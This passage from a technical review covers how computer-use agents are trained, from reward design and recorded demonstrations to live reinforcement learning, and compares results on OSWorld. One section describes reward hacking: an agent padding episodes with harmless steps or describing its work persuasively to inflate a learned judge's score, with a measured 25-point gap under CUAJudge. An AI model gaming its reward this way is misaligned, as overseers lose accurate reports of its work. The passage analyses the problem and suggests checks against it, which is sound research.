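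On the training tasks, the checkers' reward produced success rates about seven points higher with each model. Agents trained on the checkers' scores may have learned habits that suited those particular tasks. SeekJudge's more detailed reward may have helped on new tasks, but detail does not explain all of its advantage. In the one area where Wan and colleagues tried a pass-or-fail verdict from SeekJudge, it also beat the checkers, by 35.9% to 30.4%.

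SeekJudge relied partly on checkers. Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 attempts labelled by OSWorld's checkers to set the weights that combine its scores during training. In a test with one model in Impress, they used weights set on other data and SeekJudge still led by 6.1 points, but checkers had labelled some of that data too. A developer with no checkers would have to get labels from people or accept a less certain reward.

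### Learning from feedback during the episode

A live computer also gives feedback without a judge, such as an error message or a window that fails to open. ComputerSD uses this feedback as a training signal. It was trained on 222 OSWorld-Verified tasks and tested on held-out tasks and on Windows Agent Arena.

Testing on held-out tasks avoids the main weakness of training and testing on the same benchmark. But the split leaves at most 147 OSWorld tasks for testing, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about eight points. Windows Agent Arena is only a partly independent second test because it shares many tasks with OSWorld. The fairest evidence of new skill would come from its tasks that were not adapted from the 222 OSWorld training tasks.

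### When extra rewards change what the agent learns

Adding rewards for progress can teach the agent to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when this cannot happen in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can represent how close the agent is to finishing. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus:

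F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards add up to:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

The terms in the middle cancel, so if the potential is always 0 when the episode ends, the total is −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started. The agent's actions can't change this total, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward of another form will lead to a worse policy in some environments.

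In the VLC task, suppose the desktop has a potential of 0 and the open preferences window has a potential of 0.3. The agent earns 0.3 by opening the window and loses 0.3 by closing it, so it gains nothing by repeating the two actions. If it instead received a plain bonus of 0.3 for every opening, an agent that opened and closed the window ten times would earn 3, more than the reward of 1 for completing the task.

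This kind of shaping does not help basic GRPO. All attempts at a task start in the same state, so shaping adds the same total, −Φ₀, to each attempt's reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. Shaping can help only a method that gives different steps different weights, such as one with a critic.

Rewards that help GRPO distinguish between failed attempts also change the training objective, even when the checks are perfect. Suppose a cautious approach to a six-part task always passes five checks but never the sixth, while a riskier one passes all six 70% of the time and none otherwise. With equal partial credit for each check, the cautious approach earns 0.83 and the riskier one averages 0.70, so training would favour the approach that never completes the task.

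Learned judges usually break the theorem's conditions. SeekJudge's step scores are not changes in a potential, so they don't cancel. If harmless steps score +1 and harmful ones −1, a path with one harmful step averages 0.6 over five steps and 0.9 over twenty. An agent could therefore raise its reward by adding harmless steps, unless the judge penalised the longer path enough. If the judge reads the agent's text, the agent may also be able to raise its score by describing its work more convincingly. The theorem also assumes that the original reward is correct and stays in place, but SeekJudge replaces it.

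Wan and colleagues measured how much this happened while they trained Qwen3-VL-8B. They scored every training attempt with both the judge and OSWorld's checkers, then compared how much each pass rate rose.

| Reward during training | Rise according to that reward | Rise according to OSWorld's checkers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checkers | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 |
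| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 |

The agent's score from CUAJudge rose sharply during training, but its score from the checkers rose only a sixth as much. Some of the difference could come from checker mistakes. In a separate review of 71 attempts on which a judge and the checkers disagreed, a person agreed with the judge 48 times. Still, the gap between the agent's two scores grew by 25 points, which suggests that it learned to score well with CUAJudge without doing the tasks. Developers who train with a judge can watch for this by keeping checkers for some tasks and comparing the two scores throughout training.

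These rewards help little if the agent never tries a useful action. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) therefore combines checkable tasks with demonstrations of behaviour that an agent is unlikely to discover on its own.

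## Training and testing on recorded demonstrations

An open model trained only on recorded demonstrations reached 45% on OSWorld in 2025. Its developers first had to convert the raw recordings into training data, and most of the improvement came from that conversion and from adding more data.

### The case for CUA-Suite

Nayak and colleagues find that OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena lack dense supervision, and they want to supply it with data for training agents in both planning and grounding. They recommend continuous video because most datasets save only one screenshot per action, which discards the cursor's path and how the screen responds as the cursor moves.

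They also publish such data, so they are partly arguing for their own product. About 70 hired annotators made up tasks in 87 open-source applications, such as Blender for 3D modelling and GnuCash for accounting, and carried them out while software recorded the screen at 30 frames per second. The annotators then drew a box around every visible element in 56,000 screenshots and named it, which produced 3.6 million labels, or about 64 per screenshot. Each task took 60 to 90 minutes, including quality checks. If that holds for all 10,000 tasks, the total is 10,000 to 15,000 hours.

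Fifty-five hours across 10,000 tasks averages about 20 seconds each, so most of the tasks must be short. Nayak and colleagues call the collection more than 2.5 times as large as ScaleCUA, the largest earlier open dataset, because it has 6 million video frames and ScaleCUA has 2 million screenshots. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because thirty frames from one second of recording are nearly identical, while each screenshot in a conventional dataset usually goes with a separate action. The number of actions is a better measure of size for teaching an agent what to do next.

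The experiments test existing models on the new recordings. At each step, a model received the instruction, the last five recorded actions and the current screenshot, and had to predict the next action. Of the clicks and drags predicted by OpenCUA-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, 37.7% landed within 50 pixels of the recorded point. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 16.5%. Distance is a crude measure because a click 30 pixels away may still hit the right button, while one 10 pixels away may hit its neighbour. A person therefore also judged 576 of the larger model's steps. The model chose the right action 85.9% of the time but the right place on the screen only 52.4% of the time. Overall, 57.6% of its steps were correct.

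The paper's abstract gives a "task failure rate" of about 60%, although no agent carried out a task in these experiments. The figure seems to be the share of predictions that missed by more than 50 pixels.

These results support the claim that professional software is hard for the models tested. They don't show that training on the recordings would help, because Nayak and colleagues report no agent trained on them. Nayak and colleagues also leave the comparison between video and screenshots to future work. Aarash Feizi and colleagues used the labelled screenshots to train GroundNext, a model for grounding, which means finding elements on the screen. Its 3-billion-parameter version scored 50.6% on OSWorld-Verified when OpenAI's o3 did the planning, which is evidence that the labels are useful for grounding. The best evidence on whether recordings can teach an agent to plan comes from a different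 dataset.

### From a screen recording to training steps

*OpenCUA* describes AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 demonstrations on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, with an average of 18.6 steps each. Annotators installed a recording program on their own computers and worked as they normally would. Turning a recording into training data then took four stages:

1. **Recording.** The program saves a video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and the accessibility tree. The annotator reviews the recording before uploading it, and a second person checks the task.
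2. **Merging.** One task can produce thousands of signals. Software combines them into the actions an agent can take, so that a series of key presses becomes a line of text, and Ctrl followed by C becomes a single shortcut. It discards mouse movements except where they begin or end a click or drag.
3. **Pairing.** Each action needs the screen that the person saw when deciding on it. The frame just before a click is a poor choice because the cursor is already on the target, and a model could learn to click wherever the cursor is. The software therefore goes back to the moment before the mouse began to move.
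4. **Adding reasoning.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes an explanation for each step, because a log records what the person did but not why.

In the VLC task, for example, the raw log of one step might contain a hundred cursor positions, a button press and a button release. Merging would reduce these to a single click on "Save". The pairing stage would attach a screenshot of the preferences window with the cursor not yet on the button, and the added text might explain that the new folder is entered but the change won't take effect until the agent saves it.

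The fourth stage uses one model in three roles. A reflector compares the screens before and after the action and decides whether the step was correct. A generator writes the reasoning, using a screenshot with a red marker where the annotator clicked. A summarizer rewrites vague instructions and grades the demonstration. Because the generator is given the action, it writes a plausible justification that may differ from the annotator's real reason.

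Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless demonstrations. *OpenCUA* accepts some mistakes, because a person who opens the wrong menu and then closes it shows how to recover. Training skips the mistaken step so the model doesn't learn to imitate it, but the reasoning for later steps can mention the error and explain the correction.

Nayak and colleagues use the same method with a newer Claude model and get about 497 words per step. According to a note in their dataset comparison, they release the code for generating this text but not the text itself, so anyone who wants it has to pay for the model calls.

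### How much reasoning, data and model size contribute

A model trained directly on pairs of screenshots and actions from about 27,000 demonstrations scored only 4.4% on OSWorld. *OpenCUA* reports 18.5% with about the same number of demonstrations after adding the reasoning and making the other changes to the training method.

Reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference, because the full method also mixes in general text and exercises in locating screen elements. Separate tests changed one part at a time, all with the same base model, Qwen2-VL-7B:

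| Change | OSWorld score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning replaced by longer reasoning that reflects on errors | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| One format of reasoning replaced by a mixture of three | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| 7,000 Ubuntu demonstrations increased to 27,000 from three systems | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| Model writes its reasoning before acting, instead of only the action | 16.9% | 18.5% |

The three formats in the second row are the action alone, the action with reasoning, and the action with reasoning and a description of the screen. Training on all three worked better than training only on the action with reasoning, even though the agent used only that format during the test. Using a full description of the screen during the test made results slightly worse, apparently because it mentioned many things unrelated to the task.

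Some of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Three runs of another model, OpenCUA-7B, ranged from 23.1% to 26.2% under the same 15-step limit, so a difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. The gains from mixing formats and from adding data are larger, about 20 and 32 tasks respectively.

Most of the extra demonstrations in the third row came from Windows and macOS, yet they helped on Ubuntu. Even so, models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld, and those trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on Windows Agent Arena. The gap between the two groups was narrower on Windows Agent Arena, perhaps because it shares several open-source programs with OSWorld.

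Larger models scored higher, but their training also differed. The versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 26.6%, 34.8% and 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 100 steps. The smallest learned from one large mixture of data, while the other two trained in two stages. The largest also had more human demonstrations and 8,000 trajectories produced by an agent built on o3, and this extra data may explain part of its lead.

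Before training on recorded demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 3.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 5.0%, so size alone had achieved very little. None of the OpenCUA models used reinforcement learning, which shows that a general image-reading model can reach a moderate OSWorld score without learning from sparse rewards. That score, 45%, is still about half of what the leading agents reached in 2026.

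Annotators recorded about ten AgentNet tasks an hour, whereas writing a single OSWorld task and its checker takes about three hours. The recording took six months and cost around $20,000. Generating the reasoning cost about 60 cents per task, which brought the total to about $32,000, or less than 8 cents per step.

That price doesn't include training. Training OpenCUA-7B took 128 high-end GPUs eight days, or about 24,600 GPU-hours. The model learned from 41,428 demonstrations, nearly twice as many as the project published, because Moonshot AI released only 5,000 of the Ubuntu recordings it annotated. A developer who trains on the public data may therefore not get the same result.

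### Demonstrations without human annotators

Both AgentNet and CUA-Suite depend on people to record their work. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-360°*, had AI agents do the work instead. They collected questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint from help pages, forums and search logs. Most, such as how to make text bold, were too vague to carry out, so a language model matched each one to a prepared document and rewrote it as a specific instruction about that document. Only 66 documents covered about 95% of the questions.

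An agent built on GPT-4o attempted every task, and one built on GPT-4.1 retried the failures. Together they completed about 26% of the tasks. The agents could call functions inside the Office programs and read the names and positions of buttons from Windows, so the recordings contain exact labels that no person had to draw.

GPT-4.1 also judged which attempts had succeeded. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 86 of 100 sampled attempts, which could still leave many bad demonstrations among those accepted. If half of the 14 disagreements were failures that GPT-4.1 passed, they would make up 7 of the roughly 26 attempts accepted in every hundred.

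The dataset contains more than 1.2 million steps, but 1.09 million of them come from failed attempts and about 132,000 from successful ones. Mu and colleagues keep the failures because they might be useful for reinforcement learning. Failures also include screens that successful demonstrations never reach, but a model that simply imitated them would learn the mistakes too, so someone first has to work out which actions were wrong. The paper's main results don't test whether training on failures helps.

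Training on the successes improved step-matching. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, working from screenshots, went from 17.5% of steps right to 50.1%. But the training and test steps came from the same two agents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a model could improve partly by learning how those agents tend to operate Word. The main results include no live test that would distinguish this from skill at the task.

Software tutorial videos on the internet provide many demonstrations, but they don't come with a log of clicks and keystrokes. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reconstruct that log from the video. The model could learn to do this from OpenCUA's recordings, which contain both the video and the true actions.

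They began with 55,000 YouTube videos and kept the parts where a cursor was visible most of the time, which removed slides and talking heads. One model then marked when each action happened and what kind it was. A second identified details such as where the person clicked or what they typed. GPT-5 wrote a short reason for each step, using the tutorial's narration. The 39,000 videos they processed yielded 1.52 million steps, more than three times as many as AgentNet.

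The labels are much less reliable than a log. On recordings with known actions, 88% of the actions the first model reported were real, and it found 70% of all the actions that occurred. It found only 8% of individual key presses, which often leave little trace on the screen. People checked 500 reconstructed actions from new videos and found the details right in 66% of them. In training data made this way, the screen would sometimes change with no action to explain it.

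Training on the videos still helped. Lu, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the reconstructed steps and then on a smaller set of human demonstrations. It scored 15.8% on OSWorld-Verified with a 50-step limit, compared with 13.3% when they used half of the video data and 9.3% when they used only the human demonstrations. The model trained on all the videos had about four times as much data in total as the one trained only on demonstrations, so the comparison shows that adding noisy video helps, but not how video compares with an equal amount of clean data.

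| Dataset | Who did the tasks | Steps | Source of the action labels | Best OSWorld score after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCUA (the recordings in CUA-Suite) | Hired annotators | Total not given | Input log | None reported |
| AgentNet | Hired annotators and students | About 421,000 | Input log | 45.0%, with additional data |
| GUI-360° | AI agents | 132,000 successful, 1.09 million failed | Agent's own log | None in the main results |
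| VideoAgentTrek | Makers of online tutorials | 1.52 million | A model's reconstruction | 15.8%, with human demonstrations |

The OSWorld scores in the table can't be used to rank the datasets, because the models differ in size and total training. Only two of the four datasets have a live result, and CUA-Suite's argument that agents need dense recordings is based on other people's experiments.

### How small errors add up

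Imitation learning gives the model a penalty at each step according to how unlikely it considered the recorded action. In the notation from earlier sections, the usual loss over N recorded steps is:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aₜ | ℓ, hₜ, oₜ)

If the model gives the recorded action a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.11. At 10% it is 2.30.

When the demonstrations include reasoning, the model learns to predict each token of the reasoning as well as the action. When each step has hundreds of words of explanation and one short line of code, most of the loss comes from the explanation unless the developer gives the action extra weight. A model could therefore lower its loss considerably by writing more like Claude while still clicking in the wrong place.

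The loss also doesn't reflect the consequences of an action. In the VLC task, clicking "Cancel" would ruin the attempt, while opening the same menu with a keyboard shortcut would be harmless, but both count as departures from the recording. And because the loss covers only the screens that the demonstrator reached, it doesn't measure how the model behaves after an error takes it to a different screen.

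If an agent never repairs its errors, as in the earlier calculation, and gets 95% of steps right, it would complete 21% of 30-step tasks (0.95³⁰). It would need 97.7% accuracy per step to complete half of them. Even at 99% accuracy, it would complete only 4% of 318-step tasks, and *OSWORLD 2.0* allows up to 500 steps.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how errors compound when an agent can earn something at every step, as a self-driving car does by staying on the road. The reasoning is as follows:

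1. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step on the demonstrator's path.
2. The chance that it has left the path by step t is then at most tε.
3. In the worst case, it earns nothing after leaving the path. With one point available per step, its expected loss at step t is at most tε.
4. Over T steps, the total expected loss is at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The total grows roughly with the square of the task's length. With a 1% error rate, the limit is 1.2 points for 15 steps and 4.65 points for 30, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the possible loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square intuitively by the learner's inability to recover from a mistake.

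This bound can overstate the loss on OSWorld, which scores the whole task rather than each step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general bound in which the loss is at most proportional to RTε, where R is the largest total reward available in an episode. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows with the square of the number of steps. With one pass-or-fail score, R is 1 and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps. At a 1% error rate over 30 steps, it allows success to drop by up to 30 points, close to the 26 points in the simple calculation.

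Foster and colleagues also prove that, with the logarithmic loss above, the number of demonstrations needed for a given level of performance doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. Their bound for a predictable demonstrator is proportional to R log|Π| / n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the model could learn. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't make the imitator worse.

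This doesn't contradict the 21% and 4% above, which were calculated for a fixed accuracy per step. A longer demonstration contains more examples, so the same number of demonstrations can produce a more accurate model, and this can cancel the effect of having more steps to get right. But the theorem only applies if the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. R and the complexity of the possible policies must also not grow too large.

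Computer use probably violates at least the first of these conditions. OpenCUA's models normally see three recent screenshots and short notes on earlier steps, while the annotator can remember an email read ten minutes earlier. The recordings also came from more than 600 people, who would often take different routes to the same result. Foster and colleagues show that unpredictable demonstrators are harder to imitate, and that error can again grow with the square of the task's length when reward accumulates at every step. The theorem is a good reason not to treat compounding errors as inevitable, but it doesn't guarantee that recordings alone will be enough for long tasks.

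One remedy is to label the screens that the model itself reaches. In DAgger, published by Stéphane Ross and colleagues in 2011, the model acts and an expert provides the correct action at each step. How much this helps depends on how well the expert could recover from a single mistake. An expert can undo an accidental deletion with Ctrl+Z but can't recall an email sent to the wrong person. Foster and colleagues prove that DAgger has no advantage over ordinary imitation in the worst case. It also requires a live environment and an expert who keeps providing labels.

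Training on recordings alone can teach an agent to recover from some mistakes. In one live test, *OpenCUA*'s agent had to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It mistakenly opened the Chrome Web Store and clicked "Sign In", then decided that it didn't need an account, went back and found the right button on another page.

Such recoveries were unreliable. The project ran one of its smaller models on OSWorld 16 times with deliberate randomness switched off, so the runs differed only in small details such as the computer's date. The model passed 20.1% of tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once in 16 runs. For many tasks, a trivial change on the screen determined whether the model succeeded.

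### Testing against several accepted actions

The recordings can also serve as a cheap test. AgentNetBench, *OpenCUA*'s static benchmark with several accepted actions per step, has 61 Windows tasks and 39 macOS tasks held back from training. Its scoring depends on the kind of action:

- A click or drag must land inside a box around the target.
- Typed text only has to be close to the reference, measured by the number of characters that differ.
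- A key press or keyboard shortcut must match exactly.
- A scroll must start in the right area and go in the right direction.
- The agent must stop at exactly the right step, neither earlier nor later.

An agent can still lose points for a good action that no annotator thought of.

According to *OpenCUA*, live success in 15-step episodes follows a power law in these scores. Compounding errors would produce such a curve. If every task took n steps and the agent never corrected a mistake, its live success rate would be its step accuracy raised to the power n.

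| Agent | Steps right on AgentNetBench | OSWorld-Verified, 15 steps | OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

The overall trend is clear, but a difference of a few points on AgentNetBench is a poor guide to the difference in live success. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was only six points behind OpenAI's agent in step accuracy, yet OpenAI's agent completed about six times as many live tasks. Five agents from a few model families are too few to show how reliable the relationship is.

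OpenCUA-7B beat OpenAI's agent on the recordings in AgentNetBench but lost to it on the live machine, by 1.7 points at 15 steps and 4.8 points at 100. The OpenCUA paper acknowledges that its models have an advantage on AgentNetBench, since they trained on the same kind of recordings and use the same set of actions. OpenCUA-7B also stopped at the right moment in only 44.3% of tasks, against 80.0% for OpenAI's agent. This barely affects its average score because stopping is only one step per task, but an agent that stops too early fails a live task however good its other steps were.

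Results from Lu, Xu and colleagues show that scores on the two kinds of test can be only loosely related. Their base model got 38.5% of steps right on AgentNetBench and 4.5% of tasks right on OSWorld. Training on human demonstrations raised the first score by almost 26 points and the second by less than five. Adding the videos raised step accuracy by only 5.2 points, to 69.3%, but increased live success by half, from 9.3% to 14.1% with a 20-step limit.

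Even static scores for the same model can differ between papers. *OpenCUA* gives 48.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AgentNetBench, almost ten points above the figure from Lu, Xu and colleagues. A different prompt or output format could explain the gap. Running every agent with the same settings matters as much here as on a live machine.

The relationship between the two scores is likely to be weaker for longer tasks, because an agent working through saved screens never has to notice an error, recover from it or remember what it has already changed. *OpenCUA* predicts that the scores will match only under a low step limit, which leaves few steps for recovery.

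In the experiment with tutorial videos, raising the step limit in live testing from 20 to 50 added 1.7 points for the agent that had learned from the videos and nothing for the one that hadn't. Lu, Xu and colleagues think the long tutorials, which averaged 39 steps, taught the first agent to persist and correct itself. The gain is only about six tasks, so this explanation is tentative. But a test that supplies the correct screen after every step could not have detected the difference.

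Developers will find AgentNetBench most useful for comparing versions of the same model during training, when they can easily spot a sudden drop in click accuracy or a failure to stop with few resources. Choosing between agents for work that takes 50 or 100 steps still requires a live environment.

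## Whether agents need both demonstrations and live training

Most recent open computer-use agents learned first from recorded demonstrations and then from live rewards. This combination clearly works, but whether the demonstrations are necessary is much less clear, because almost nobody has trained the same model with and without them.

Nayak and colleagues' claim that agents need dense supervision as well as live benchmarks could mean three things:

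- Agents need demonstrations to start. Without them, an agent succeeds so rarely that it has no rewards to learn from.
- Agents need demonstrations throughout. Even an agent that often succeeds will stop improving unless new demonstrations keep arriving.
- Demonstrations are merely cheaper. Live training alone would eventually reach the same score, but at a higher price.

A team that needs demonstrations only to start training can buy them once, while a team that needs them throughout has to keep buying them. Nayak and colleagues hired annotators to provide demonstrations, but most of the systems below learned largely from recordings of other AI agents.

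### Early evidence from MiniWoB++

In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues trained an agent on the 104 small web tasks of MiniWoB++. The agent learned from human recordings and from its own rewards at the same time, with equal weight on each. Its average score matched that of people. Agents that learned from only the recordings or only the rewards did much worse.

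This took 2.4 million demonstrations, which 77 people recorded in about 6,300 hours, or roughly 23,000 per task at nine seconds each. With a thousandth of that data, about six hours, the agent overfitted and did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. The original MiniWoB had only 17 hours of demonstrations, which helps explain why imitation had seemed to achieve so little.

One of the tasks, booking a flight, has more than 1.9 billion possible variations, and an agent that clicks at random will almost never complete one. Demonstrations help with this problem, but the agent used them from the first update to the last, so the experiment doesn't show whether it needed them throughout or only to start. Humphreys and colleagues also ran each condition only once.

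The result is weak evidence about current models, because this agent started from scratch with a vocabulary of 370 words. A current model has been trained on a lot of text about menus and date fields before it attempts its first task, so it has much less to discover by chance.

### Demonstrations followed by live rewards

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of each training stage. Qwen2.5-14B scored 15.2% on OSWorld before training, 31.9% after imitation learning, 42.0% after a first round of reinforcement learning and 45.8% after a second. The paper's best agent, which used a different model, scored 48.9%.

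For the demonstrations, annotators wrote tasks with checkers, and the team expanded these to about 8,000. Several closed-source models attempted each task. When they all failed, the team tried again with a model chosen at random for each action, and some of these attempts succeeded. The team kept only the successful attempts, which had more than 180,000 steps in total. It then ran reinforcement learning on a subset of the same tasks, using the checkers' results.

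Imitation therefore added 16.7 points and live training added 13.9. Live training took 360 updates of up to 512 episodes each, or about 184,000 episodes if every batch was full. Collecting the imitation data also took machines and model calls, including those used in the closed models' failed attempts.

These figures don't show that imitation was necessary. A model that succeeds 15.2% of the time already earns some rewards, and Lai and colleagues gave it 16 attempts at each task. They didn't report a run that skipped imitation. The 103 ready-made functions the agent could call, such as ones for editing spreadsheets, probably also contributed to the starting score. A similar set-up raised GPT-4o's score from 11.2% to 26.2% without any training.

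Imitation learning was useful between the two rounds of reinforcement learning, using recordings the agent had produced itself. After 180 updates, the agent had almost stopped improving and its choices had become less varied. Lai and colleagues then fine-tuned it on successful attempts from earlier in its training. The score barely changed, at 41.5%, but the agent's choices became more varied again, and the next round of live training earned higher rewards than a comparison run without the fine-tuning.

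ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that mixes the two kinds of training more thoroughly. Its starting model, Seed-thinking-1.6, has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. The training data included tutorials, synthetic examples and recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked. Annotators also supervised the agent on a live machine, accepting its proposed action at each step or replacing it with a better one. Like DAgger, this method produces corrections for the screens the agent itself reaches.

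In the final training cycle, UI-TARS-2 scored 43.0% on OSWorld after imitation and 47.5% after reinforcement learning, a gain of about 17 tasks. It reached 50.6% on Windows Agent Arena, compared with 42.1% for its predecessor, but the UI-TARS-2 report doesn't show how much of that gain came from each stage.

The 4.5-point gain on OSWorld is a poor measure of what live training contributed. Most of the computer-use tasks in reinforcement learning took place in a browser, so practice on desktop programs might have added more. The imitation data also included successful attempts by models from earlier rounds of reinforcement learning, so live training had already contributed to the 43.0% score.

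For many of the web tasks, UI-TARS-2 itself judged whether an attempt had succeeded, and its judgment determined the reward. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, it scored 83.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed successes and false ones, and it counted a fairly large number of failed attempts as successes. Training still worked, and the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* suggests this is because a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps, so a mistaken reward still encourages some good behaviour.

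Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, describe one of the strongest open recipes so far. They started from Qwen-3.5-27B and raised its score from 54.6% to 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified and from 40.7% to 56.2% on Windows Agent Arena. Their data came from software tutorials on YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili, in four steps:

1. A model splits each video into tasks and reconstructs the actions.
2. It breaks the tasks into small reusable operations, each with its own starting conditions and check.
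3. It combines operations into new tasks, choosing how many operations and applications each one involves.
4. An agent attempts the new tasks on real machines. If it fails, a model finds the step where the attempt went wrong, restores a snapshot from before that step and describes the problem without giving the solution.

Restoring a snapshot saves the useful part of a failed attempt. On tasks that combined 40 operations across three applications, the share of successful recordings was 49.8% with snapshot restoration, compared with 14.6% when starting over the same number of times.

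Yu and colleagues used about 115,000 tasks for three rounds of imitation and another 12,000 for reinforcement learning, with the checkers' results as the reward. Gains from imitation had begun to level off on the easier benchmarks by the last round. Reinforcement learning then raised the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 by about 15 points, to 36.9%.

The untrained model could already pass more than half of OSWorld's tasks, but its partial score on *OSWORLD 2.0* was 0.8%. It may therefore need demonstrations to start learning long tasks but not short ones.

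CUA-Master also offers some support for using outside data throughout. The model improved less when it annotated the data for its own next round than when a stronger model annotated it. This fits Li and colleagues' argument, in their survey of agent environments, that a fixed dataset eventually becomes too easy for an improving model. But the dataset also grew each round, from 63,000 tasks to 101,000 and then 115,000, so the later gains may have come partly from the added data.

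The table compares the stages in these three systems and in CUA-Gym, described earlier. The ComputerRL and UI-TARS-2 results are labeled OSWorld, the benchmark's original name, while the other two systems' results are labeled OSWorld-Verified.

| System | Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After live training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComputerRL, stage-by-stage test | Qwen2.5-14B | 15.2% | 31.9% | 45.8% |
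| UI-TARS-2, final cycle | Seed-thinking-1.6 | not reported | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| CUA-Gym | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% | about 53% | 62.1% |
| CUA-Master | Qwen-3.5-27B | 54.6% | no exact figure | 80.2% |

Imitation doubled the score of the model that began at 15.2% and slightly lowered the score of the CUA-Gym model, which began at 54.5%. A strong model may have little to gain from a few thousand ordinary demonstrations. CUA-Master suggests that far more data on harder tasks can still help one, though the systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

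### Training with fewer human demonstrations

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) removed people from the training process. GPT-4o wrote more than 4,000 tasks from screenshots, and the team used 725 of them. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, judged each attempt four times and gave a reward only if all four verdicts were "success". It saw every screenshot from the attempt but none of the agent's text.

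The agent trained first on the generated tasks, then on OSWorld's own test tasks, with rewards from the judge instead of the checkers.

| Model | Before | After generated tasks | After test tasks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 17.7% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Aguvis-7B | 3.0% | 4.1% | 4.9% |

Only the middle column of results tests skills on new tasks. For UI-TARS, the 0.5-point gain is smaller than the variation between test runs. Its score on feasible tasks rose more, from 11.3% to 14.7%, but it became worse at recognising infeasible tasks. Judging by the percentages, it passed about 11 more feasible tasks and 10 fewer infeasible ones.

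The "zero human cost" in the paper's title refers only to this extra training. Both models had already learned from demonstrations. UI-TARS's training data included tutorials, public trajectories and ByteDance's own annotations, and Aguvis learned from expert recordings with added reasoning. ZeroGUI therefore shows that live training can continue without new human demonstrations, but not that an agent can start without any.

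Yang and colleagues also compared ways of learning from the agent's own attempts, on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC. Fine-tuning on a stored set of successes gave 22.4%, fine-tuning on fresh successes gave 24.5%, and reinforcement learning gave 27.2%. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is only about four tasks, but it is consistent with the advantage for live practice that Lu and colleagues had found when they trained on OSWorld with ARPO.

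*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the demonstrations but reduced the human work. Strong agents completed 168 tasks from OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena, and people checked that each recording was correct, efficient and free of harmful side effects. In each recording, GPT-5.1 picked three to five moments when the screen offered new possibilities, such as a newly opened settings window, and proposed other tasks that could begin there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then carried out those tasks.

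This produced 1,777 successful recordings at $0.47 each, compared with about $1.40 each for AgentNet's human recordings with their added reasoning. Some of the cheaper recordings are wrong, since people agreed with the automatic verifier on only 87 of 100 recordings it accepted.

Wei and colleagues then trained three models on equal numbers of trajectories from different sources and tested them on OSWorld tasks that they had not used to make the data:

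| Model | No extra training | Newly written tasks | Human recordings | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.8% | 17.8% | 16.4% | 20.6% |

All three models scored higher when trained on ANCHOR's recordings than on AgentNet's human recordings, by four, seven and nine tasks out of 214. Training on ANCHOR's recordings also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on Windows Agent Arena from 23.1% to 30.8%. But ANCHOR's recordings began in the benchmarks' own environments, while AgentNet's came from annotators' computers. The test tasks were new but used the same applications, so some of ANCHOR's advantage may come from its recordings being more similar to the test.

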